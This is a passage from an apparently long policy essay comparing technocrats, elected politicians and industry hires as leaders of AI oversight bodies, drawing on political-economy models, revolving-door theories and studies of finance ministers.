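where θ is the policymaker's ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Nobody knows the policymaker's ability in advance, not even the policymaker, and outsiders see only y. Effort is costly, and each extra unit costs more than the last. Politicians and officials have the same ability on average, so the model gives experts no head start in knowledge. They differ only in what they want.

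Officials want to look able to their professional peers and to future employers. When those people see a good result, they put part of it down to ability and the rest to luck. The share they credit to ability is

σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

where σθ² is the variance of ability, meaning how widely it differs between people, and σε² is the variance of luck. This share is also what an official gains in reputation from one more unit of effort. Peers expect officials to work hard, so the effort does not fool them, but an official who slacked would look less able than they are.

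Politicians want re-election. Voters keep a politician whose result is at least as good as they would expect from an average replacement, so effort pays only if it lifts the result over that bar. The gain from one more unit of effort is the height of the bell curve of possible results at its centre:

1 / √(2π(σθ² + σε²))

If results vary more, the curve is flatter and effort makes less difference to the election.

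Suppose both jobs are equally attractive and the variance of luck is 1. If the variance of ability is also 1, another unit of effort gains the official 0.50 and the politician 0.28, so the official works harder. If the variance of ability is only 0.1, the gains are 0.09 and 0.38, and the politician works harder. Society should therefore give officials the difficult tasks, where ability varies widely and matters more than effort, and give politicians the tasks most people could do if they tried. Alesina and Tabellini write that officials are better at hard tasks because "they have stronger incentives to pretend that they are gifted".

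Luck weakens both incentives, but in Alesina and Tabellini's formulas it weakens the official's faster, although they conclude that it favours neither side. If the variance of ability is 1 and the variance of luck rises from 1 to 9, the official's incentive falls to 0.10 and the politician's to 0.13, so the politician now works harder than the official. The case for experts therefore depends on somebody being able to tell good work from luck. Alesina and Tabellini think peers can do this better than voters can for technical work, which reduces the problem.

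They then changed the task to dividing a cake among three voters. A politician needs only two of them, so gives each half and the third nothing. This secures enough loyalty that the politician can work less and still win. Officials work as hard as before, because peers judge them on the size of the cake. Voters who do not know which group they will be in should prefer an official if they can trust the official to share fairly. If they cannot, cautious voters should prefer the politician, who will at least look after a majority. Politicians always want to keep this kind of task, which may be why independent agencies almost never set taxes.

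The sequel, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Tabellini, 2008), covers policymakers with several tasks. Politicians do better when nobody is sure what society wants and policy may have to change, or when the losers need compensation. Bureaucrats do better when politicians would focus too much on the short term, or when vested interests have a lot at stake.

### Three AI tasks

An oversight body that can hold back an AI model has to measure what the model can do, decide how much risk is acceptable, and settle who bears the losses if the release is delayed. Under the technocratic model of oversight, no one person does all three.

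The case for experts is clearest in measuring dangerous capabilities, such as how far a model can get in a simulated cyberattack. Few people can do this well, and other testers can repeat the work and find the mistakes. But the measurements are noisy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned in July 2026 that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment". Results carry uncertainty that testers do not report, and AI systems change between measurements. Until that improves, even peers will sometimes mistake a lucky tester for a good one, which makes the case for experts weaker than it looks.

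Setting an acceptable level of risk is different, because an official's peers can judge how well the official meets a goal already chosen, but not whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is low enough. The public's view may also be unclear and may change, which favours politicians. Alesina and Tabellini cite Britain, where politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Two considerations favour officials instead, since AI companies have a great deal at stake in a loose limit and the limit has to last for years. On balance, an elected politician should probably set the limit, preferably before anyone knows which company's model it will stop.

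Deciding who bears the cost of a delay is a question of distribution, like dividing a cake. If a review holds up a release for a month, the developer loses sales, its customers wait, and a rival may catch up. An official could handle this under a rule written in advance, such as the same waiting period for every company or a fixed formula for compensation. Without such a rule, the official would be choosing who gains and who loses, so a politician should decide instead. The politician might favour whichever group has more votes or money, but voters could at least object at the next election.

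### When parties agree to give up power

Nonpartisan experts can help only if politicians are willing to delegate to them. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, concluded that politicians delegate some tasks, but generally not the ones society should want them to. Merzoni and Trombetta (2024), in *The Political Economy of Technocratic Governments*, examined why parties would let technocrats run a whole government, as Italy's parties did with Mario Monti.

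In one model, a government and an opposition divide a budget among the government's voters, the opposition's voters and a public good that helps everyone. Each party prefers its own voters to the public good and dislikes money going to the other side. The government proposes a division, and the opposition accepts it or obstructs it. If the opposition obstructs, the delay shrinks the budget, and either the government still wins or the old division stays. Alternatively, the two parties can agree to call in technocrats, who spend everything on the public good and, if competent enough, make the budget bigger.

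The government gives up the most, so it is harder to persuade. Suppose a party values each unit spent on its own voters at 0.6 and each unit of public good at 0.4, the whole budget currently goes to the public good, and obstruction wastes a tenth of it. A government with an even chance of beating the opposition would accept technocrats only if they could enlarge the budget by at least 12.5%. A government with a 90% chance would want an increase of about 30%, so being fair-minded would not be enough to get technocrats appointed.

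Political polarisation can make an agreement to bring in technocrats more likely. A government that would rather fight than compromise has more to fear from losing when it strongly dislikes the other side's share of the budget. Merzoni and Trombetta found more technocratic governments in polarised European countries between 1989 and 2015, though they call this evidence only suggestive. The parties may still miss a deal that would help both, because neither can bring in technocrats alone and each may expect the other to refuse.

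In a further version of the model, technocrats care about their reputations. Someone whom everyone already admires has little reputation to gain from working hard, so a better reputation can make parties less willing to appoint them. This is a small argument against appointing the most famous scientist available to lead an AI agency.

An AI agency handles only a small part of what a government does, so parties would presumably hand it to nonpartisan experts for a smaller gain in competence. But a government firmly in power has little reason to give up control of AI oversight. The White House's effort to bring the American testing centre under closer control is consistent with this, although it is a single case.

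### Calls for expert AI bodies

Several people proposed more independent AI bodies in 2026. Mukunda wants a nonpartisan federal agency. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, suggests a body of about five members, ideally independent of the president, because a group deliberates more and brings in more views than a single head. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts, and DeepMind would be one of the companies it tests. The body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded overseer of American stockbrokers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from the agency's first day.

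American law now obstructs the independence that Majone described. He relied on a 1935 Supreme Court ruling that presidents could not dismiss regulators over policy disagreements. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the court decided by six votes to three that presidents may dismiss such regulators without giving a reason, with a partial exception for the Federal Reserve. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss the commission's members only for good cause. Nobody could enforce that promise, and by Majone's reasoning people would discount it. The three main bills in Congress do not attempt this kind of independence. All of them would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

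Even experts with secure jobs might not be independent of the industry. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials work hard to impress potential employers, and in AI many of those are the companies under review. Mukunda compares a researcher's salary of $1.5 million with a government salary of $150,000. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) warns that a few companies hold so much of the expertise and computing power that governments may come to depend on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them.

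The effect of outside job prospects on officials depends on what the hiring companies reward. If they hire testers who find flaws that others missed, an ambitious official will test thoroughly, and in the model a higher outside salary makes the official work harder. If they prefer officials who caused no trouble, the same ambition does harm. Alesina and Tabellini avoid this problem by assuming that peers judge officials by how well the public does. Merzoni and Trombetta leave capture by special interests to later research.

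The danger is probably greater for some tasks than for others. A company can benefit from learning about a flaw and may well admire the tester who found it, but it is less likely to admire an official who held back its product for three months. Komaitis proposes spreading expertise across many connected institutions, which would also give officials more peers to impress and more places to work afterwards, outside the companies they oversee.

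## The case for elected politicians

Some objections to expert rule would stand even if every expert were honest and none wanted a job at an AI company. People disagree about what a good decision on AI would be, and supporters of elected politicians think that only elected officials have the right to settle these disagreements. They also argue that politicians have more to lose from their mistakes than experts do and know better how to get things done in government.

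### What parties do

*Will vs. Reason* (Caramani, 2017) compares three ways of representing people. Under party government, parties offer rival programmes, and voters choose between them and can later punish the winner for breaking its promises or governing badly. Populist leaders claim to carry out the will of the people. Technocrats claim to work out by reason what is best for the country, assuming that voters lack the time or knowledge to do so.

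Caramani thinks populists and technocrats have a good deal in common, though they seem to be opposites. Both assume that a country has a single common interest which somebody can discover, so neither has much use for parties, which speak for parts of society. Neither leaves much room for an opposition, since populists see their opponents as corrupt and technocrats see theirs as irrational. Technocrats might tell workers who object to being replaced by an AI system that they have misunderstood the economics, when the workers understand it well and expect to lose out.

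Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti argue in *Populism and Technocracy* that without parties, politics loses what they call mediation. Suppose a trade union wants to protect call-centre jobs, a hospital wants to train a diagnostic model on patient records, and a start-up wants light rules. A party that hopes to win all their votes has to mediate by deciding how much each will get and defending the result in public as good for the country. An expert agency can consult the same three groups, but it does not need their support, so it has less reason to find a compromise they can accept.

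They tested their argument on the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon, who defends independent agencies because a majority is only part of the people and somebody should represent the whole. In their view, Rosanvallon treats parties as if they were lobbies and assumes that the common good exists before anyone argues about it. If that were so, it would be hard to explain why the people who understand the common good best should not rule. But if people work it out by debating and voting, no expert can know it in advance.

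None of this shows that an AI agency needs an elected head. Caramani compared pure types, and an expert running one agency under a party minister is far from technocracy. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti also say they are not trying to prove that party democracy is desirable. Their argument matters most where the law is vague, because an agency that decides for itself what counts as harm is doing what parties normally do.

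### Decisions that science cannot settle

The political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) asked in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, whether nuclear weapons were too complicated for democracy. He imagined two defence strategies. One makes nuclear war unlikely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the United States. The other makes war more likely, but it would kill about a quarter of the population.

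If the chance of war were 1% under the first strategy and 4% under the second, the average number of deaths would be the same. An expert could calculate this, but could not say whether a country should prefer a small chance of being wiped out or a larger chance of a disaster that most people would survive. Dahl thought experts had no special ability to answer such questions, and that their training might even dull their moral sense.

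Supporters of expert agencies often accept this and propose that politicians set the acceptable level of risk while experts measure it. Dahl thought these tasks were harder to separate, and AI gives some reason to agree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the limits used in Britain's nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Whoever sets such a threshold also decides how much danger other people will live with, even though it reads like a technical specification.

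*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which almost 97% of experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment as soon as a model crossed a risk threshold. Deciding when to halt is harder. Testers can estimate how often a warning sign is a false alarm, but they cannot say how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one disaster, when each might delay a useful product by months.

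Decisions about jobs and privacy are even less technical. An economist can estimate how many people a system will put out of work and how far it will lower prices, but no estimate shows how many jobs a given fall in prices is worth. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of "values laundering", in which a government lets an AI system settle such a trade-off, making the choice look neutral. Leaving the decision to a committee of experts could have the same effect.

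### Who has the authority

AI companies currently make many of these choices themselves. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that Americans have mostly set safety limits for dangerous systems through debate among elected representatives, regulators and experts, and that AI developers now want to set their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it defined acceptable risk, because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what they would accept.

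Some people in the AI industry agree that they should not have the last word. At the Vatican in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Olah (2026) said that people who think AI is best left to computer scientists like him "are mistaken". *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone* (Wagman, 2026) reports that Amodei has also said AI leaders, himself included, should not decide the technology's future. These statements were easy to make, since neither man gave up any power by making them.

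In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, a critique of the principles Anthropic wrote for its models, Abiri (2026) argues that no democratic body currently has the authority to decide how AI should behave. He accepts that Anthropic thinks carefully and publishes its reasoning, but writes that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". The same objection could apply to an unelected public official, however careful.

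Most of this writing is aimed at companies, though, and much of it asks for something other than an elected minister. Abiri wants citizens to help draft the principles, while GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes regulators as the most legitimate people to define the limits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives its top grade for legitimacy to arrangements that a legislature has authorised after open debate, and an expert agency authorised by a clear law could presumably earn it.

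Having an elected minister does not guarantee that the government will consult the public. Canada has had a minister for AI since 2025, yet an article in Stuff (2026) criticized the country for asking technical experts rather than citizens which uses of AI were acceptable. Canada's online consultation in October 2025 lasted 30 days. The democratic argument therefore supports having elected legislators set the terms of AI oversight more strongly than it supports having a politician run the testing.

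### What politicians stand to lose

A minister who makes a serious mistake can lose the job, the seat in parliament and any hope of higher office. The minister's party can also lose votes, which gives colleagues a reason to notice the mistake early. An appointee can lose only the job and, as Alexiadou points out in *Technocratic Government and Economic Policy*, has made no commitments to voters.

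Alexiadou's example is Aart Jan de Geus, a Dutch trade union official who became employment minister in the early 2000s and reformed disability benefits. De Geus told her that someone from outside starts with "no obligations, no open bills to other people". He meant this as an advantage, and it probably was one for the prime minister who wanted the reform, but people who relied on the benefits might reasonably have preferred a minister with some obligations.

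The political scientist Lorenzo De Sio thinks technocratic governments also weaken the habits that let voters punish politicians at elections. According to The Conversation's summary of his argument, parties stop making hard choices, and voters who conclude that their votes have no consequences stay at home or back extreme parties in protest. In Italy's 2013 election, after Monti's government, the populist Five Star Movement won the most votes in its first national contest. But Monti governed during a deep recession and made painful cuts, which would have angered voters under any prime minister.

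### Getting things done in government

An AI oversight body depends on politicians for its money and legal powers. Cabinet departments compete for funds, and the finance minister will ask what should be cut to pay for more AI testing. A minister who has supported colleagues' requests in the past, or who leads a group whose votes the prime minister needs, has a better chance of getting the money. A technocrat can make a good argument but has little to offer in return for support.

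Legal powers are harder to get than money. The government has to find time for a bill in the parliamentary timetable, and a coalition partner may think the rules will drive away investment. Members will propose amendments, some to improve the bill and others to wreck it. A minister who has sat on committees with them for ten years is more likely to be able to tell which are which. Alexiadou concludes from her own research and that of others that political experience and a senior position in a party are crucial to a minister's effectiveness.

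A body whose leader lacks these advantages may be ignored, as the American testing centre was under Fall. An appointee without a party usually depends on whoever made the appointment, so if that person loses interest, nobody else has much reason to defend the work. Senator Budd, by contrast, could publicly ask the White House to let the centre publish its reports, because the president cannot dismiss him from the Senate.

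But the American case is weaker evidence than it seems, because an elected politician in Fall's job would have had the same small budget and lack of legal powers. Members of Congress also cannot hold executive office, so in the United States the case for elected politicians is mainly an argument for giving AI oversight strong backing in Congress. And people can learn political skills without standing for election. De Geus had spent years negotiating for a trade union, and thought he succeeded partly because he understood "the rules of the game".

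### Replies to the case

Elections are a weak way to punish mistakes in AI policy. As Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti note, voters choose between whole programmes, so someone who dislikes a government's AI rules may still vote for it because of its tax policy. Few voters could tell whether a minister had set a testing threshold too high, at least until something went wrong. If a mistake leads to a catastrophe, voting the minister out will not undo it. The threat of losing office works best when an opposition party, a committee or a newspaper can find the mistake first and explain it to voters.

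Elections also reward quick results. Caramani describes a common complaint that parties have become too responsive, choosing policies that do well in opinion polls and the media over necessary but unpopular ones. Alexiadou offers a partial answer from budget policy. Governing parties in Europe often write spending targets into detailed coalition agreements, and she considers this perhaps their most successful way of committing to them, because each partner polices the others. Parties could do the same with AI rules, but a coalition agreement lasts only as long as the coalition, so it would not resolve Majone's worry about what the next government will do.

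The hardest objection for supporters of elected politicians to answer is that a minister without technical knowledge depends on officials anyway. Dahl's own lecture gives an example. The official who looked after the briefcase with the American nuclear codes from the Johnson to the Carter administration wrote that no new president got more than one memo about its contents. No president could open it either, because only aides, junior officers and the head of the White House military office knew the combination. Voters had chosen the president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but he could not have carried out that decision without people they had never heard of.

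In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy, Dahl wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". He still concluded in 1985 that experts should be governed rather than govern. Experts had made their own mistakes, such as putting several warheads on each missile, which critics had correctly predicted the Soviet Union would copy. Dahl opposed giving experts power permanently, but distinguished this from delegating authority that people can take back.

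AI might make ministers less dependent on officials. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that legislators and judges could get cheap expertise by asking AI systems whether an agency had decided correctly. This would be less reassuring in AI policy, where the system giving the advice might be a product of a company under review.

National elections also exclude most of the people a global disaster would affect. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* makes this point about nuclear weapons, and it applies to AI models used around the world. This exclusion weakens a politician's claim to speak for everyone at risk, but an expert appointed by the same government has no better claim.

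### Politicians who are also experts

The obvious compromise is an expert politician, whom some researchers call a "technopol". A technopol in charge of AI policy could question the testers' methods and then take the results to cabinet, and would still answer to voters.

Elected politicians with relevant expertise are hard to find. Alexiadou cites research on Britain suggesting that governments turn to outsiders partly because their own members of parliament lack expertise. Neither of the elected AI ministers in Britain and Canada made his career building or testing AI models, but few of Europe's technocratic ministers have a scientific background either.

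AI experts may stay scarce in parliaments for longer than economists did. An economist can spend ten years rising through a party and still know most of what a finance minister needs, but a machine learning researcher who did the same would enter office knowing systems that were no longer in use. Parties could promote AI experts faster, as Britain's Labour Party did with Narayan, but they would give up some of the long screening that Strøm describes.

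## The case for people from the AI industry

Most people who know how to train or test a frontier model work for a handful of companies, or did until recently. Party politics and the civil service don't teach these skills, so a government that wants them may have to hire these people. Supporters of hiring from industry also question the usual worry about the revolving door, arguing that an official who hopes for a job in industry may enforce the rules more strictly than one who plans to stay in government.

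### What companies know

Competition leads AI companies to keep much of what they know about their models secret, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Policymakers get infrequent briefings that tend to be general and sanitised. Weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, CISA, the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

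Even with access, testers can easily misread a result. A model's score depends partly on the software around it, so testers have to experiment to find out what it can do at its best. They also have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Someone who has done this work at an AI company should be faster at it and less likely to be misled.

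The field also moves quickly. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, did about as well on cyberattack tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If a company's new model has a dangerous skill, a government may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same skill, which is too little time for an official to learn the subject from scratch. But the knowledge of people from industry starts to go out of date as soon as they leave, so a government that relies on them needs to keep recruiting.

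Britain has officially accepted the argument from scarcity. Its civil service normally has to fill posts by fair and open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the AI Security Institute asked for exceptions in 2024 on the grounds that it needed skills that "could not be found across government" and that its candidates were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The commission let the institute hire a small number of people this way, with technical and behavioural interviews, and later raised the limit. Open competition also stops officials from simply hiring their former colleagues, and the exceptions weaken that protection. The commission publishes the exceptions it approves, but only for senior grades.

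### What governments can pay

The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advert *Misuse Red Team* lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 is civil service salary and the rest, almost half the total, is a special allowance. The maximum was also £145,000 in April 2025, according to an advert copied on the job site Jobijoba. Since then, the basic salary at that level has risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount.

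Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty", according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Star. Such people are probably unusual, and their choices don't show how many other experts turned the job down.

The Institute for Progress based its estimates for the American centre on a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington, and thought senior researchers would need more. With overheads, each person would cost about $350,000, so the centre's $15 million budget would cover about 43 people if it bought no computing power. The think tank estimated that the centre needs $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July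 that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He too wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty". The bill under discussion would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor thought the centre needed closer to $100 million.

The EU's AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with low taxes, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It then had neither a head for its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The office has grown despite the low pay. By 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities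 within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 more enforcement posts. Candidates had to be EU citizens, pass a standard EU recruitment test and apply by September 2026 for jobs that would open during 2027, a longer wait than most machine learning researchers are used to.

Money may now limit the testing bodies more than a lack of candidates does. In one job notice, NIST used a special power to hire directly because of a "severe shortage of candidates". But by the end of September 2026, none of the American centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Britain's AI Security Institute had no open technical posts in late November either. It may have filled its posts, but that explanation is less likely for the American centre, which is much smaller and has been through months of upheaval.

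The shortage is also a better argument for hiring from outside government than for hiring from AI companies. The British institute employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Xander Davies, who leads its attempts to break through models' safeguards, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The first member of the EU office's safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND. Petropoulos and Reddel also argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Commission should look beyond its own officials for a lead scientific adviser, because good researchers will not join an office whose leader is poorly qualified. A respected university scientist could attract them as well as a former company executive could.

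### What insiders might find

People sometimes add that insiders know where companies hide their problems. A former employee may know which internal tests a company runs, and so which results are missing from the file it hands over. They might also ask whether the company tested the version of the model it released, or how much time its safety team had.

Industry experience matters most if regulators see only part of what companies do. The Star reported that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute are not told how companies train their top models, but the institute describes its access to companies' development approaches as "privileged". Both can be true if companies share some things and withhold others, in which case it helps to know what to ask for.

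But much of what the institute finds does not depend on inside knowledge. Its testers sent one chatbot thousands of automated prompts and got it to explain how to make anthrax. That takes skill, but someone who had never worked for the chatbot's maker could do it. An insider also knows one company best and usually owes it confidentiality.

### How the revolving door could make officials stricter

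The traditional worry is about a quid pro quo, in which officials who want jobs in the industry they oversee go easy on the companies that might hire them. This can happen without an explicit deal. Thomas Wollmann, an economist quoted by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, thinks officials more often just learn to keep their future careers in mind when they make decisions.

Under the human-capital theory, the same ambition has the opposite effect. Zheng explains in *The revolving door* that employers cannot directly observe an official's ability, so officials show it through their work. An enforcement lawyer who wins a difficult case proves an understanding of the rules that companies will pay for. This is close to Alesina and Tabellini's model, in which officials work hard to look able.

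The human-capital argument is strongest when the future employer benefits from strict enforcement. Zheng's main example is lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for firms that defend clients against it. Those firms get more work when the commission brings more cases. An AI developer pays the fines and bears the delays itself, so the argument will be stronger in AI if many former officials go to law firms, auditors or testing companies instead.

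In a variant that its proponents call "regulatory schooling", people join a regulator to learn its rules and leave when companies need that knowledge most. *Why regulators should go to work on Wall Street* (Pathe, 2014) describes how the economists Lucca, Seru and Trebbi developed this idea for banking. Regulatory schooling also gives officials a reason to complicate the rules, because complicated rules make former regulators more valuable to companies.

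Zheng takes this further with a market-expansion theory, in which officials try to increase demand for the services they plan to sell later. They may bring more cases, seek higher penalties and prefer vague standards to clear limits, because companies need advice to interpret vague standards. A draft American bill would require frontier AI companies to have a licensed auditor, according to Transformer. Under such a law, an official who hoped to join an auditing firm would benefit from rules that required a lot of auditing. Strict enforcement of this kind may do little to improve safety.

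Seru worries that barring moves between regulators and industry would leave regulators without skilled staff. He and his colleagues found that the most educated banking regulators were already the quickest to leave. Sheila Bair, who ran the agency that insures American bank deposits and later became a director of Banco Santander, instead wanted regulation to be a lifelong career, with a permanent ban on regulators joining banks they had regulated.

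Governments have made AI oversight even less like a lifelong career. The EU's new contracts last one year and can run to six at most. The American centre's job notice allowed extensions of up to four years, and Britain's hiring exceptions are for fixed periods. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (America First Policy Institute, March 2026) proposed a reserve of technical experts who would serve without interrupting their private careers. Short terms help with the pay gap, because more people will accept a low salary for two years than for twenty. But most of these experts will soon need another job, so it matters which theory is right.

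### Shared assumptions

Critics of the revolving door also object to what they call cultural capture, which can affect even officials who never think about their next job. An official who spent five years at an AI company, sold all their shares and has no wish to return may still believe that more powerful models are coming whatever governments do, that companies' safety teams are mostly competent, and that the way to measure danger is to test what a model can do. These beliefs may be correct, but if everyone involved in a decision learned them at the same few companies, nobody is likely to ask for the evidence.

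Conflict-of-interest rules cover money and contracts, so they cannot detect whether an official shares the industry's view of AI. New staff at the American centre have to declare their financial interests within 30 days. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. The sale is strong evidence that he was not motivated by money, but it does not show whether he shares Anthropic's view of AI.

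People can also be fond of an old employer. Finance professor Kimberly Cornaggia used "memory bias" to explain why credit analysts seemed generous to the states they had grown up in and left. "I remember happy things about the place," she told Chicago Booth. An official might remember a company the same way and trust its assurances a little too readily.

Supporters of industry hires can reply that professors and career civil servants have shared assumptions too. It is also unclear which way the bias would run in AI, since someone who gives up most of their income to test models for dangers is probably more worried about AI than the colleagues who stayed behind. The British institute studies whether models behave as intended, known as alignment, and whether people could control a model that did not. Safety teams at AI companies favour the same subjects. The institute may have chosen them because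 they are the right subjects, or because its staff brought them from industry. The practical remedy is to mix people from different backgrounds rather than write another disclosure rule, and the institute does this by also recruiting from universities and intelligence agencies.

### Telling the theories apart

The theories predict different behaviour, which makes it possible to test them.

| Theory | Which officials act differently | What they do | When the effect is strongest |
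|---|---|---|---|
| Quid pro quo | Those who later join a company they oversaw | Go easy on that company | Shortly before they leave, and where outsiders cannot see the decision |
| Human capital | Those who later take jobs that reward expertise | Enforce more strictly and accurately than colleagues who stay | When industry is hiring, and where others can judge their work |
| Market expansion | Those who hope to sell advice on the rules | Bring more cases and prefer broad powers and complicated rules | When they write rules as well as enforce them |
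| Shared assumptions | Those who came from the industry, whatever they do next | Accept its view of which risks matter | From their first day, probably fading with time |

A test has to look at decisions company by company, because an average could hide an official who is strict with most companies and lenient with one. The timing of moves is another clue. If officials got jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave for banks when enforcement is intense. The schooling theory implies that more should leave, which is what Lucca and his colleagues found. Longer cooling-off periods would also help tell the explanations apart. Because they delay any future job, they should weaken both the favours and the showing off, but leave shared assumptions unchanged.

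An official's leniency towards a future employer does not prove that the two made a deal, however. Ben Lourie, an accounting researcher who studied stock analysts, pointed out that a company is unlikely to hire someone with a low opinion of it. A record of strictness can also mislead, because ambitious officials may choose the cases that are easiest to win.

These tests will be hard to run in AI. A few companies do most of the hiring, so an official hoping for a job at any of them might go easy on them all, which would be hard to distinguish from sharing the industry's assumptions. The British and American testing bodies also cannot punish anyone, so researchers would have to count the flaws that testers found or failed to report instead. The EU's AI Office can fine companies and order them to correct their models, so its decisions will probably provide the clearest evidence.

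## Whether expert leaders get better results

People who argue that experts, politicians or people from industry should lead AI oversight bodies all assume that it matters who is in charge. It might not matter much, because a body's results also depend on its budget, legal powers and staff. Economists and political scientists have tested whether leaders matter in finance ministries, health ministries and hospitals.

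Their studies also help to distinguish three kinds of expertise: knowledge from studying a subject, experience of working in the field, and skill at running an organisation. A government looking for the head of an AI institute might have to choose between a professor of machine learning, a former safety researcher from an AI company and an experienced public manager, who each have a different kind of expertise.

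### Finance ministers

Finance ministers are convenient to study because the budget deficit gives a yearly measure of their work. Other ministers gain prestige by spending, while usually only the finance minister and the head of government gain from restraint. Deficits should therefore be larger under a weak finance minister than under a strong one.

*The Perfect Finance Minister* (Jochimsen and Thomasius, 2012) covers all 110 finance ministers who served in the ten West German states between 1960 and 2009. German states are easier to compare than countries because their budget procedures are nearly the same, they have almost no power to set taxes, and a revenue-sharing scheme evens out much of the difference between rich and poor states. A minister who wants a smaller deficit mostly has to refuse colleagues' spending requests.

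They modelled the deficit per inhabitant, adjusted for inflation, as

deficit this year = γ × deficit last year + effect of the minister's characteristics + economic and political conditions + state effect + year effect + error

The state effect covers whatever makes one state permanently more indebted than another. The year effect covers shocks that hit every state at once, such as an oil crisis. The value of γ was about 0.55, so roughly half of any change in one year's deficit carried over into the next.

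Jochimsen and Thomasius counted ministers as financial experts if they had worked in the financial industry, in public finance (a tax office, for example) or in academic economics or business research. Thirty of the 110 ministers qualified. Their deficits were €34 to €67 per inhabitant lower than other ministers', depending on what else the model included, which is a large difference given the average deficit of €168.

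Most of the difference came from the 15 ministers who had worked in banks or other financial firms, whose deficits were about €85 lower. For former tax or treasury officials and for academics in economics and business, the difference was only about €20, which could easily be chance. Ministers who had worked in other kinds of business had deficits €38 higher, so business experience in general doesn't seem to prepare people to manage a state budget.

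Ministers' education made no detectable difference, whether they had a degree or a doctorate or had studied economics or law. But the estimated effect of studying economics, though close to zero, had a margin of error of about €40 either way. An economics degree could have helped by almost as much as the lowest estimate for financial experience without the study detecting it.

The result for experience is also somewhat uncertain. Jochimsen and Thomasius repeated the calculation with other statistical methods and other ways of treating time. The estimate stayed between €30 and €46 in all ten versions they published but was not statistically significant in three of them.

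They also considered whether the ministers' backgrounds were a result of the deficits rather than a cause. They thought this unlikely, since a state premier has to balance regions, party wings and genders in the cabinet, which leaves little room to choose a finance minister by career. They add that if premiers appointed experts when deficits were high, the study would understate the experts' effect. But the study would overstate that effect if premiers who had already decided to save money chose bankers to do it.

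Most of the financial experts in the study were probably politicians with an earlier career in finance rather than technocrats, since 88 of the 110 ministers had sat in a parliament. Parliamentary experience seemed to help too. In three of the four models that included it, former members of parliament had deficits about €65 lower than other ministers. A lower deficit is not always a better result, however, and Jochimsen and Thomasius accept that nobody can measure the best level of debt accurately.

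A second study reached a similar conclusion about degrees. *The Personal Attributes of Finance Ministers Affect the Development of Public Debt*, a summary from the German economic research institute ZEW, covers finance ministers in 15 European countries from 1980 to 2010. Their education had no effect on public debt, and their party had hardly any. Debt was lower under ministers who had held other cabinet posts before, and it rose more slowly the longer a minister stayed in the job. The size of this last effect depended on which minister the researcher counted in years when a country had more than one.

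Finance ministries employ many economists, which may be why a minister's own degree matters so little. Officials can supply the economics, but the minister has to argue with the rest of the cabinet, and a former cabinet member will know how those arguments go.

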